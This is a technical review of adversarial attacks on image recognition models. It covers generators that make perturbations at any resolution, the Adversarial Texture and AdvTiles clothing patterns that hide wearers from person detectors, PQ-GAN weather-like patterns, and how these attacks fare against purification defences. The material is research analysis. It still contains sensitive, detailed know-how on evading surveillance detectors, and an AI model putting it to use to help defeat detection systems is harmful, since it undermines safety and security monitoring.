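Researchers can avoid these problems by making the attack at the victim's input size. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BIA, did this for Inception v3 by making the altered images at 299 pixels. An attacker who has to upload a full-size file without knowing how the victim will resize it could do worse than such tests suggest.

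### Did the earlier generators need retraining?

Gao and colleagues' claim holds for a generator with a fully connected first layer. They attribute the problem to the traditional GAN structure, but their list also includes generators that take a photograph as input and have no such layer, such as GAP's ResNet generator. Johnson and colleagues had already stated in 2016 that their design can process images of any resolution because it is fully convolutional.

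The only obstacle is rounding. If the network rounds up when it halves an odd number, an image 299 pixels wide goes through these widths:

299 → 150 → 75 → 150 → 300

The output is one pixel too wide, but the attacker can crop it. CDA's generator has an optional last layer that does this for Inception v3. With two halvings, the output is at most three pixels too wide, and it has no excess if the side is a multiple of 4. A U-Net is less flexible because its shortcuts join grids that must be the same size. If it halved the image five times, the attacker would need to pad each side to a multiple of 32.

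Poursaeed and colleagues used their method on images of different sizes, but they did not test whether a generator trained at one size worked at another. They do not give the size of their ImageNet images, though the classifiers they attacked normally take images 224 or 299 pixels on each side. They reduced the Cityscapes photographs from 2,048 by 1,024 pixels to 1,024 by 512, but an earlier attack on segmentation models had done the same, so the reduction is not evidence of a limit in the generator. They also trained new generators for Cityscapes, but this does not show that the new image size required it, because the task and the victim model had changed too.

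Gao and colleagues have a better case against GAP's universal version. Its network is trained to turn only one fixed random input Z into a successful attack. An attacker could feed it a larger Z to get a larger pattern, but that pattern might be much weaker.

BIA is a counterexample to the claim. Zhang and colleagues trained its generators on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, then used them without retraining on images with sides of 32, 96, 299 and 448 pixels. The output was always the same size as the input. They published this in January 2022, before Gao and colleagues' paper, whose list omits BIA.

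In the version of *Scale-Free and Task-Generic Attack* published in 2024, Gao, Lin and colleagues repeat the claim about retraining but cite only two works for it, AI-GAN and *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. The second work's generator also alters photographs instead of starting from a latent code.

The 2022 version also has a table of which earlier attacks are "scale-free", and it lists a stored universal perturbation as one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about GAP, because a stored array fits a new size only if the attacker stretches, repeats or recomputes it, whereas a fully convolutional generator can produce a new perturbation at that size.

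### What would make an attack independent of resolution?

The disagreement is partly about words, because "resolution-independent" can mean three things:

1. The generator runs at any image size.
2. Its pattern looks right at any image size.
3. The attack is equally strong at any image size.

Even if a generator can run on images of any size, its pattern may not look right at every size. A raindrop 30 pixels wide covers 13% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide photograph but only 1.5% of a 2,048-pixel-wide one. To look the same on the larger photograph, it would have to be 274 pixels wide.

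Gao and colleagues' generators learn from example patterns of 256 by 256 pixels and output patches at the same scale, so their raindrops should stay about the same size in pixels on any photograph. Small drops may still look natural. They show patterns at six sizes, from 128 by 408 to 896 by 896 pixels, with smooth joins between the patches, but do not report how well the attack works at each size.

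Making a pattern look right can also conflict with keeping the attack strong. If a raindrop grows with the photograph, its edges spread over more pixels, so a victim model that works at full size receives a different signal. If the raindrop stays the same size in pixels, it may disappear when a victim model shrinks the photograph.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of image size on attack strength. To do so, researchers would need to attack the same photographs at several sizes, with the same generator, victim model and limit on the perturbation. They would also need to measure the victim's accuracy on clean images and under random noise at each size, because resizing alone can cause mistakes.

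BIA's results cover a wide range of image sizes, but the datasets and victim models vary too. The table shows the drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points, under a generator trained against VGG-16 with an L∞ limit of 10. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft each average three classifiers. The last column gives the drop under DIM, an iterative attack that adjusts each image directly and so has no generator trained at a particular size.

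| Images | Side in pixels | Accuracy without an attack | Points lost to BIA | Points lost to DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 93.8% | 36.4 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 74.3% | 51.8 | 29.5 |
| SVHN | 32 | 96.0% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| STL-10 | 96 | 77.6% | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Birds | 448 | 86.9% | 39.0 | 19.1 |
| Cars | 448 | 93.6% | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| Aircraft | 448 | 92.1% | 46.7 | 24.5 |

BIA's effect does not rise or fall steadily with image size, and at 32 pixels alone it ranges from 5.6 to 51.8 points. The two attacks also rank the seven datasets in the same order. BIA's poor results on SVHN and STL-10 therefore probably reflect the datasets or their classifiers rather than a generator working at the wrong size. Image size could still have some effect, because both attacks rely on a surrogate trained on ImageNet, which may be less useful to them at unfamiliar sizes.

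The closest thing to a controlled experiment on size used a stored pattern rather than a generator. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked systems that search a collection for pictures similar to a given one. These systems accept images of different sizes, and resizing can weaken an ordinary universal perturbation. To counter this, Li and colleagues resized each training image to a random size and the pattern to match, then updated the pattern.

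They compared several ranges of training sizes. The scores measure the average relative fall in the quality of the search results, so a drop from 80 to 40 counts as 50%.

| Training sizes in pixels | AlexNet system | VGG-16 system |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| 1,024 only | 24.7% | 30.4% |
| 768 to 1,024 | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| 512 to 1,024 | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| 256 to 1,024 | 56.9% | 63.7% |
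| 128 to 1,024 | 53.2% | 61.9% |

Every range of sizes did better than either single size, and the best range, 256 to 1,024 pixels, more than doubled the effect. The worst result came from using 362 pixels, the size at which the search systems had been trained. But Li and colleagues varied the sizes used to make the pattern, and did not report how its strength changed with the size of the attacked image. Random resizing may also have helped by giving the attack more varied training images, which would improve it even if every attacked image were the same size.

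## How can a generator cover an image of any size?

A generator that starts from a latent code can make patterns of any size in two ways. The code can have a height and width, so that a larger code gives a larger pattern, or the generator can produce small patches that fit together. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the first approach to cover clothes. Gao and colleagues (2022) used the second, patch quilting, to cover photographs with rain, snow, drops or dirt.

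### Adversarial Texture: a latent code with height and width

Hu and colleagues wanted to make clothes that hide the wearer from a person detector. Earlier attackers printed a single patch on a T-shirt, which worked only while the patch faced the camera. Covering the cloth with copies of the patch does not fully solve the problem, because the camera may see the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next. Hu and colleagues therefore needed a texture that fools the detector whichever part the camera sees.

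The generator has seven convolutional layers and no fully connected layer. During training, the latent code is a 9 by 9 grid with 128 numbers at each position, and the output is 324 by 324 pixels, so each position corresponds to 36 pixels in each direction. With the same weights, a 29 by 57 grid would give an output of 1,044 by 2,052 pixels, enough to cover a Cityscapes photograph.

Each training step works as follows:

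1. Draw a random code and generate a patch from it.
2. Randomly change the patch's size, contrast and brightness, add noise, and bend it as cloth bends.
3. Paste the patch onto the people in a training photograph.
4. Run the detector and average the confidence scores of its boxes.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to lower U − I, where U = (confidence + α · roughness) / β.

Roughness is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 10, 12 and 11 has a roughness of 3, while a row with 0, 255 and 0 has a roughness of 510. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

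I stands for mutual information, which measures how much a patch reveals about the code that produced it. Without this term, the generator could output the same pattern for every code. Hu and colleagues derive the term from a target distribution in which a patch has a probability proportional to e⁻ᵁ, so lowering U by 1 makes a patch about 2.7 times as likely. The mismatch between the generator's distribution q and this target p is

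KL(q‖p) = average of U − entropy of q + constant

Entropy measures how varied the patches are. All the variety comes from the code, so Hu and colleagues could replace entropy with mutual information.

A second network, T, estimates the information. It receives a patch with either the patch's own code or an unrelated one, and outputs a score. The estimate is

−average of log(1 + e⁻ᵀ) over matching pairs − average of log(1 + eᵀ) over other pairs

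If T gives every pair a score of 0, the estimate is −1.39. If it gives matching pairs 3 and other pairs −3, the estimate rises to −0.10. Training adjusts both networks to raise the estimate.

### Why should every crop work equally well?

If the filter (1, 2, 1) is applied along a row of independent random numbers, each with a variance of 1, every output is a weighted sum of three numbers and has a variance of 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. The variance is the same at every position because the filter and the distribution of its inputs are the same everywhere. The next layer therefore also receives inputs with the same statistics at every position, and so on up to the finished texture. Hu and colleagues prove this by induction over the layers.

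So two crops of the same size are different images drawn from the same distribution. If the generator's patches fool the detector on average, crops of the same size from a much larger texture should too.

The proof ignores the borders, though. Each layer pads its input with zeros so that the output does not shrink. At the end of the row, one of the three weights therefore multiplies a zero, and the variance falls from 6 to 5. Hu and colleagues say that this padding avoids the boundary problem, but it preserves only the output's size and does not preserve its statistics.

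Borders matter most during training, when the code is small. If the first layer has 3 by 3 filters, padding affects the outermost ring of positions, which makes up 40% of the training code (32 of 81 positions) but only 10% of a code with 29 by 57 positions. Later layers widen the affected ring. An attacker can trim the edges of a finished texture, but the generator will still have learned from patches that lie largely near a border.

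The proof also treats each layer as an ordinary convolution that does not enlarge its input, but the generator enlarges the code by a factor of 36, so moving the code by one position moves the texture by 36 pixels. Strictly, two crops follow the same distribution only if their positions differ by a multiple of 36 pixels. Other crops might contain slightly different parts of each 36-pixel cell, but this should matter little in a crop hundreds of pixels wide.

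### Tiling the code instead of the picture

Random codes give usable textures, but some fool the detector better than others. After training, Hu and colleagues froze the generator and searched for the most effective code. Searching directly for a code large enough to cover a whole garment would have been difficult, so they optimised a small unit of 4 by 4 positions and repeated it.

At each step of the search, they cut a 9 by 9 piece from the repeated unit at a random position and ran it through the generator. They then adjusted the unit to lower U. In one dimension, if the unit is a b c d and the cut starts at c, the generator receives

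c d a b c d a b c

Hu and colleagues call this toroidal cropping. Joining the left edge of the unit to its right edge, and the top to the bottom, gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has no edges. The unit has only 16 possible starting positions, so there are few arrangements to search.

To make the cloth, the attacker repeats the unit as many times as needed and runs the whole code through the generator once. The filters process d next to a the same way they process b next to c, so the texture has no seam where two copies of the unit meet. Away from the outer border, it repeats every 4 × 36 = 144 pixels. The unit contains 2,048 numbers regardless of the cloth's size.

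### Testing the texture on photographs

Hu and colleagues trained and tested their attack on the Inria Person dataset, which has 614 training and 288 test photographs of pedestrians. They first pasted random crops of each texture onto people in the test photographs and measured the average precision (AP) of the YOLOv2 detector. A lower AP means a stronger attack. They treated the boxes YOLOv2 predicted on the unaltered photographs as correct, so its AP without an attack is 1.000 by definition.

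The comparison included two earlier patterns. AdvPatch is a 2019 patch for a piece of cardboard that a person holds up, and AdvTshirt is a 2020 T-shirt design. TC-EGA is the full method, and the four rows above it show versions with parts left out.

| Pattern | Can cover any size | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | Yes | 0.963 |
| AdvPatch, pasted whole | No | 0.352 |
| AdvPatch, tiled and cropped | Yes | 0.827 |
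| AdvTshirt, pasted whole | No | 0.744 |
| AdvTshirt, tiled and cropped | Yes | 0.844 |
| Pixels optimised directly, 300 by 300 | No | 0.606 |
| Pixels optimised directly, 900 by 900 | No | 0.855 |
| Pixels optimised directly, 300 by 300, toroidal cropping | Yes | 0.664 |
| Generator with a random code | Yes | 0.470 |
| Generator with a searched code (TC-EGA) | Yes | 0.362 |

AdvPatch is slightly stronger than TC-EGA when the whole patch is visible, but it loses most of its effect when only a random crop of the tiled patch is visible. With TC-EGA, the detector's AP is nearly the same in both cases.

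The generator seems to contribute more than the search. Removing the search raises the detector's AP by 0.108, while removing the generator raises it by 0.302. But the version without a generator also repeats every 300 pixels instead of 144, and its search has to set 270,000 pixel values instead of 2,048 numbers. In Huang and colleagues' tests on classifiers, shorter repeats often made a stronger attack, so the longer repeat may explain part of the 0.302 rise. Huang and colleagues optimised pixels because they considered generators hard to train, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the extra training can be worthwhile, at least against a detector.

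Large textures are difficult to optimise directly. Each training step used a crop of 150 by 150 pixels, which covers a quarter of the 300-pixel patch but only one thirty-sixth of the 900-pixel patch, so each part of the larger patch receives far fewer updates in the same number of steps.

### Testing the clothes

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the textures on polyester and had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a circle, 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors. The researchers took 32 frames from each of the six videos, or 192 per garment. Frames from one video resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 192 photographs of different people would be.

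Hu and colleagues report that the TC-EGA T-shirt lowered YOLOv2's AP to 0.359, while AP for the other T-shirts stayed between 0.952 and 1.000. This contrast makes the other patterns look less effective than they were, because AP counts every box the detector outputs, even at low confidence. If the detector finds a person with a confidence of only 0.15, AP remains perfect as long as no false detection ranks higher.

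Hu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector missed the person when it ignored boxes below a given confidence, averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A person found with a confidence of 0.15 counts as missed at eight of the nine. The tiled patches had some effect from several directions, but their average miss rate stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. The TC-EGA T-shirt's average miss rate was about 1.0 from the front and back, and lower from the side, where the camera sees less of the cloth.

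The table gives average miss rates for T-shirts made against four detectors. Each column of figures is for one T-shirt, and the last two rows are for detectors that Hu and colleagues used only to test transfer.

| Detector tested | YOLOv2 T-shirt | YOLOv3 T-shirt | Faster R-CNN T-shirt | Mask R-CNN T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.743 | 0.518 | 0.617 | 0.547 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
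| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| RetinaNet | 0.182 | 0.453 | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.695 | 0.575 |

T-shirts with random colours scored 0.087 against YOLOv2 and 0.000 against the other three main detectors, so the attacks do work on the models they target. How well an attack transfers to other models depends heavily on the surrogate model. Faster R-CNN detected the wearer of the T-shirt made against YOLOv2 at every threshold, while the T-shirt made against Faster R-CNN had some effect on all six detectors.

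The type of garment also mattered. Against YOLOv2, a dress scored 0.893, a T-shirt 0.771 and a skirt 0.287. Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much cloth the camera sees. The T-shirt's score here equals its indoor score, so this comparison probably uses only the indoor videos.

The texture can cover cloth of any size, but the attack still depends on how large the pattern appears in the image. The T-shirt scored 0.791 at 1.6 metres from the camera and 0.257 at 7 metres, where the person and the pattern look less than a quarter as large.

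The YOLOv3 score of 0.701 also needs caution, because Hu and colleagues measured it on frames resized to suit the attack. YOLOv3 has three branches for objects of different sizes, and most of the boxes used to train the attack came from the middle branch. The people in the videos were outside that branch's range, so the researchers halved the size of the frames before giving them to the detector. An attacker could not normally choose the size at which a security system processes its video.

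### Patch quilting: filling a grid in three rounds

PQ-GAN, Gao and colleagues' design, builds a pattern from square patches. It has three generators, each of which turns 128 random numbers, together with any neighbouring patches, into one new patch:

1. The first generator fills the cells that are in both an odd row and an odd column. None of these cells touch, so each patch depends only on its own random numbers.
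2. The second fills the gaps in the odd rows. Its input is three patches wide, with the left neighbour, an empty space and the right neighbour.
3. The third fills the even rows. Its input is a block of 3 by 3 patches, six of them filled and three empty.

The attacker joins the patches and trims the result to the photograph's size. Patches in the same round do not depend on one another, so a pattern of any size takes only three rounds. If each patch depended on the one before it, larger images would take more successive steps.

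The drawback of this shortcut is that the generator makes some neighbouring patches separately. According to the published formulas, a patch in an even row depends on the patches above and below it, but not on those to its left and right. Neighbours in these rows must still match along their shared edges, which is possible only if the generator learns to make those edges depend mainly on the rows above and below, and not on each patch's own random numbers.

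### How many patches does a street photograph need?

Suppose, for illustration, that each patch is 256 pixels on a side. A photograph 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide then needs 4 rows of 8 patches. With R rows and C columns, and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, Gao and colleagues give the following counts:

- First generator: ⌈R/2⌉ · ⌈C/2⌉ = 2 · 4 = 8
- Second generator: ⌈R/2⌉ · (⌈C/2⌉ − 1) = 2 · 3 = 6
- Third generator: (⌈R/2⌉ − 1) · C = 1 · 8 = 8

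These add up to 22 patches, but the grid has 32 cells. In the table, each number identifies the generator that fills that cell, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 | Col. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Row 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
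| Row 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The empty cells in column 8 have no neighbour to the right, and those in row 4 have none below. The last patch in row 2 also has nothing directly above or below it.

Using odd numbers of both rows and columns avoids the problem. With 5 rows and 9 columns, the three generators make 15, 12 and 18 patches, which fill all 45 cells. The result is 1,280 by 2,304 pixels, and the attacker trims 256 pixels from each dimension.

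Neither version of the paper explains how to fill an even grid, and the 2024 version by Gao and colleagues repeats the same counts. The training patterns are 256 pixels on a side and the real patches are 64 or 32 pixels, which gives grids of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8. On a 4 by 4 grid, the published counts would fill only 10 of 16 cells. Gao and colleagues show complete patterns at sizes such as 512 by 512 pixels, so their software must handle even grids somehow.

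With patches this small, a Cityscapes photograph needs many more of them. If the attacker rounds the row and column counts up to odd numbers, a pattern of rain streaks or snowflakes needs 17 rows of 33 patches, or 561 in total. Raindrops or lens dirt need 33 rows of 65, or 2,145 in total.

### Training the patches to fit together

For each of the four patterns, Gao and colleagues trained a PQ-GAN by going through the 2,000 examples eight times in batches of four, which makes 4,000 batches. Training did not involve a victim model, since the generators only had to learn what rain or dirt looks like.

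The method uses a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator scores each picture instead of labelling it real or generated. The discriminator learns to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated pictures, while the generators learn to narrow it. A penalty keeps the scores from changing too abruptly between similar pictures.

The loss has two parts. The first, the patch-quality loss, compares each generated patch with a random crop of the same size from a real pattern. This makes individual patches realistic, but a grid of them could still have visible seams.

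The seam loss compares 32 crops from the assembled pattern with 32 from real patterns. A 64-pixel crop can start at 193 positions along each side of a 256-pixel pattern, but it lines up with the patches at only four of them. Nearly every crop therefore contains a join, and if the join is visible, the discriminator can use it to tell the crop from a real one.

The published formula for the seam loss includes only the terms that train the discriminator. The generators presumably receive this signal too, because otherwise nothing would directly penalise them for a bad join.

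The evidence that the joins are smooth is mainly example pictures. Gao and colleagues also mapped which parts of the input most affect the second and third generators, and found that these were the edges between filled and empty patches. They did not measure how visible the joins are or test the method without the seam loss.

### Searching for an effective pattern

To attack a photograph, Gao and colleagues freeze the generators and adjust the random numbers from which the patches are generated. At each of 300 steps, they generate the whole pattern, blend it into the photograph with the formulas described earlier, run the victim or surrogate model on the result, and change the numbers to raise the model's loss. In a white-box attack, raindrops made this way lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3% to about 2%.

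Every patch has its own 128 numbers, so a pattern of rain streaks for a Cityscapes photograph has 71,808 adjustable numbers. Gao and colleagues tested 8, 32, 128 and 512 numbers per patch, using rain streaks on ImageNet. More numbers made the attack stronger, but the gain levelled off above 128, so using only 128 probably weakens the attack only slightly.

In the 2024 version, the search also rescales every patch's code after each update so that the smallest number becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For example, −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1. About half the numbers in the training codes were negative, but none are after rescaling, so the generators receive codes unlike those they were trained on. This could make the patterns less realistic. But almost all the attack and image-quality scores that appear in both versions are identical, which suggests that only the description of the method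 changed.

### How do the two designs compare?

Hu and colleagues make one texture for many images, while Gao and colleagues search for a new pattern for each photograph. The table compares what each design needs to cover 1,024 by 2,048 pixels.

| | Adversarial Texture | Patch quilting |
|---|---|---|
| What grows with the image | The latent code | The number of patches |
| How it avoids seams | Filters slide across the whole code | Generators see some neighbours, and training penalises visible joins |
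| Variety | Repeats every 144 pixels | Each patch has its own code |
| Numbers to optimise | 2,048 | 71,808 with 64-pixel patches, 274,560 with 32-pixel patches |
| Area generated at each search step | 324 by 324 pixels | The whole pattern |
| Goal of training | Fool a detector | Imitate rain, snow, drops or dirt |
| Appearance | An abstract texture | A natural effect |

Adversarial Texture has the stronger guarantee against seams, because the generator never joins separate pictures. It also needs less memory, because the search works on small patches whatever the final size. After the search, the attacker can generate a small area, cut out one repeat of the texture from well inside the border, and copy it across the cloth.

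The resulting texture is repetitive. An attacker could avoid this by using a large random code, but in the digital test that weakened the attack, raising the detector's AP from 0.362 to 0.470. Repetition is acceptable on printed cloth, where people expect it. In a photograph, identical raindrops every 144 pixels would look artificial, so patch quilting works better there.

The main drawback of patch quilting is the memory it needs. The attacker has to compute gradients through hundreds or thousands of patches, as well as through the recognition model, at every step and for every photograph. Gao and colleagues do not report the time or memory required.

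They acknowledge that their method can imitate only a limited range of patterns, such as rain and snow, and cannot generate landscapes. The grid may be the reason. Distant parts of a landscape must be consistent, with sky at the top and ground below, but the first generator fills its cells independently and the other two use only nearby patches. Rain doesn't require this consistency because one part of it looks much like another. Adversarial Texture has the same limitation, since its generator is designed to give every crop the same statistics.

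Gao and colleagues call their generator "the first deep learning generator that can synthesize images of any scale". Hu and colleagues' generator could already produce textures of any size. Gao and colleagues cite that work, but only as a way to change the texture of a particular area, and they do not compare the two generators. It would be useful to test whether a fully convolutional generator trained on pictures of rain, which would have a simpler design, might match patch quilting.

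### Have researchers found other ways since?

Later work on clothing has focused more on natural appearance and realistic viewing conditions than on size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) notes that Hu and colleagues still optimised their texture by pasting patches onto people in photographs. AdvCaT, a 2023 method, instead renders camouflage clothing in 3D.

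*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of joining separate pieces, by building a camouflage pattern from a set of small tiles. A formula with adjustable settings draws each tile, rather than a neural generator. Each tile has a label on each of its four sides, and two tiles fit together if the labels on their shared side match.

The attacker optimises both the tiles and their layout. Each cell in the layout has a score for every tile. The attack adds random noise to these scores, then fills the cell with the highest-scoring tile. A small change in the scores usually does not change which tile is chosen, so the gradient would be zero. The attack therefore calculates the gradient as if each cell contained a mixture of tiles, weighted by probability.

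Four losses guide the search:

- The detection loss is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the person.
- The edge loss penalises neighbouring tiles whose labels do not match.
- The seam loss adds up the colour differences between adjacent pixels on either side of a join. For example, pixels of (100, 80, 60) and (110, 80, 50) contribute 20.
- The diversity loss is 0 when the layout uses all tiles equally and about 1 when it uses only one.

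AdvTiles had an average success rate of 86.2% in digital tests on several detectors. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed the earlier attacks they tested, including Adversarial Texture. They trained it on 3D renderings of a clothed person and tested all the attacks on images made the same way, which may have favoured AdvTiles. It also learns a layout on a fixed grid for one set of clothes. Matching labels would help an attacker extend the pattern, but the new cells would have no learned scores, so AdvTiles is not a size-independent generator.

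Another possibility is a network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Such a network could produce an image of any size, because the attacker would request the colour of every pixel. Perlin noise works this way too, but with a fixed formula instead of a trained network.

The closest recent work uses coordinates in the victim model, not in a generator. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that enlarge a small picture by any chosen factor. These models compute the colour at each requested coordinate. An earlier attack compared the entire enlarged picture before and after the perturbation, so the computation it required grew with the factor. The new attack divides the enlarged picture into one block for each pixel of the small version, then compares colours at a few random points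 in each block. At a factor of 30, each block has 900 pixels, but the attack still compares only a few points in each.

This means the attack needs the same computing resources for any output size. However, the attack computes a separate perturbation for each small picture and aims to spoil the enlarged version rather than cause a wrong label. No one seems to have published a coordinate-based neural generator for attacks on recognition models.

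## How well do the attacks survive defences in image classification?

Most defences for image classifiers either retrain the model on attacked images (adversarial training) or clean each image before it reaches the model (purification). A very simple kind of purification shows why the shape of a perturbation might matter. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) shifted every CIFAR-10 test image by 1.5 pixels in each direction. The new positions fall between the original pixels, so each new value has to be estimated from its neighbours.

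The classifier was 94.8% accurate on clean pictures and 0% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Setting each new value to the average of the four nearest pixels raised accuracy under attack to 42.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 85.2%. Copying the nearest pixel instead gave only 0.9% accuracy under attack, so it was the averaging, rather than the shift, that removed the perturbation.

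Averaging cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. If two neighbouring pixels change by +8 and −8, their average stays the same. But a raindrop 30 pixels wide brightens neighbouring pixels together, so their average is brighter too.

### How purification works

**JPEG compression** divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each wave by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine detail; at medium quality, the standard brightness table uses 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest wave.

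Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of +4 and −4 to a plain grey block. The checkerboard's strongest wave has a strength of about 26, and 26/99 rounds to zero, so the checkerboard disappears. If the attacker instead brightens the whole block by 4, the strength of the average changes by 32, which is exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives.

**High-frequency suppression** works on the whole image at once. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into waves, removes those above a cut-off frequency and rebuilds the image from the rest.

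**HGD**, short for high-level representation guided denoiser, is a trained U-Net that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. It learns from pairs of clean and attacked photographs by minimising

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ the cleaned one, and f the features in a late layer of a classifier. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. An error that is small in pixels can grow as it passes through the classifier, and comparing features penalises such errors.

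**APE-GAN** learns from similar pairs but trains as a GAN. Its generator cleans the attacked image, while a discriminator learns to tell cleaned images from original ones.

**Defense-GAN** needs only clean images for training. For each incoming image x′, it searches for the latent code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x′‖², and the classifier receives G(z) instead of x′. A GAN that has never produced raindrops should return a picture without them, but it must also reproduce everything else in the photograph.

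**DiffPure** adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noisy image is

√a · x′ + √(1 − a) · noise

where a smaller a means more noise. With a = 0.84 and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, or about 51 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of 16 shrinks to about 15, so the noise drowns it in any single pixel. Averaged over a region of 10 by 10 pixels, though, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 5. If the perturbation has the same sign throughout the region, it still stands out, and the diffusion model may treat it as part of the picture.

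### Defences that change the classifier or its decision

Adversarial training chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average over the training images of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum is an attack on the current model, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update needs a new attack, so training is slow. Accuracy on clean images also usually falls. The training covers only one kind of change, so a model trained on pixel changes of at most 4 or 8 has not learned to classify images with raindrops that change a pixel by 60.

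Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common label. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, and that the two most common labels have shares p₁ and p₂. No perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give R = 0.64. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224-pixel-square image by 16/255 has an L2 size of about 24.3, roughly 38 times as large. The guarantee does not cover such an attack, although the vote may still come out right.

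### Raindrops against five purification defences

Gao and colleagues tested PQ-GAN on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked ResNet-18, which classified 67.3% of the clean images correctly, and then applied each of the five purification defences other than DiffPure. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Defense-GAN | High-frequency suppression | APE-GAN | HGD |
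|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.8% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 64.7% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| Haze | 21.4% | 45.5% | 35.7% | 46.3% | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Vignetting | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.2% | 41.6% | 48.9% | 43.9% |
| ColorFool | 9.3% | 10.4% | 40.1% | 11.9% | 25.1% | 12.4% |
| Shadow | 16.7% | 18.1% | 33.4% | 18.5% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Rain streaks | 3.6% | 12.1% | 26.5% | 11.5% | 15.9% | 13.2% |
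| Lens dirt | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.0% | 12.8% | 21.9% | 12.2% |
| Snowflakes | 2.5% | 9.9% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Raindrops | 2.3% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 10.7% | 13.6% | 12.1% |

JPEG compression removes nearly all of FGSM's effect, but it restores accuracy to only 9.7% under the raindrop attack. Defense-GAN works best against all four PQ-GAN patterns, but accuracy still stays below 30%.

In the 2024 version, Gao and colleagues stress that under JPEG compression, raindrops leave accuracy 8.4 points lower than Shadow does. They do not mention ColorFool at that point, but it leaves accuracy at 10.4%, less than a point higher than raindrops do. Under high-frequency suppression, ColorFool is a stronger attack than lens dirt and snowflakes.

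Shadow was the weaker attack by 14.4 points before any defence, so JPEG narrowed the gap between the two attacks. The share of lost accuracy that a defence restores is a better measure of how well an attack survives. Raindrops lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 65.0 points, and JPEG restores 7.4 points, or 11% of the loss.

| Attack | Share of lost accuracy restored by JPEG | Share restored by Defense-GAN |
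|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91% | 90% |
| Haze | 53% | 31% |
| Vignetting | 57% | 60% |
| ColorFool | 2% | 53% |
| Shadow | 3% | 33% |
| Raindrops | 11% | 36% |

By this measure, ColorFool and Shadow survive JPEG better than raindrops do. Against Defense-GAN, raindrops have a clear advantage over ColorFool but not over Shadow.

Some of the figures should be treated with caution. High-frequency suppression and HGD have identical results for FGSM, and again for C&W, which may be a copying error because one removes fixed frequencies and the other is a trained network. The high scores for Defense-GAN are also surprising, because its GAN would have to reproduce varied ImageNet photographs well enough for ResNet-18 to recognise them. Gao and colleagues do not describe the GAN or report the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images cleaned by each defence. The 2024 version leaves out FGSM and C&W.

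The defences were probably not prepared for these patterns either. HGD and APE-GAN learn from examples what to remove, and Gao and colleagues do not mention training them on rain, snow, drops or dirt. A denoiser that has learned to remove faint noise will not necessarily remove a raindrop. Gao and colleagues took the classifiers ready-made from the PyTorch library.

### Do the patterns fool other classifiers?

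Gao and colleagues also ran the images made against ResNet-18 on four other classifiers, without any defence.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | MobileNet v3 |
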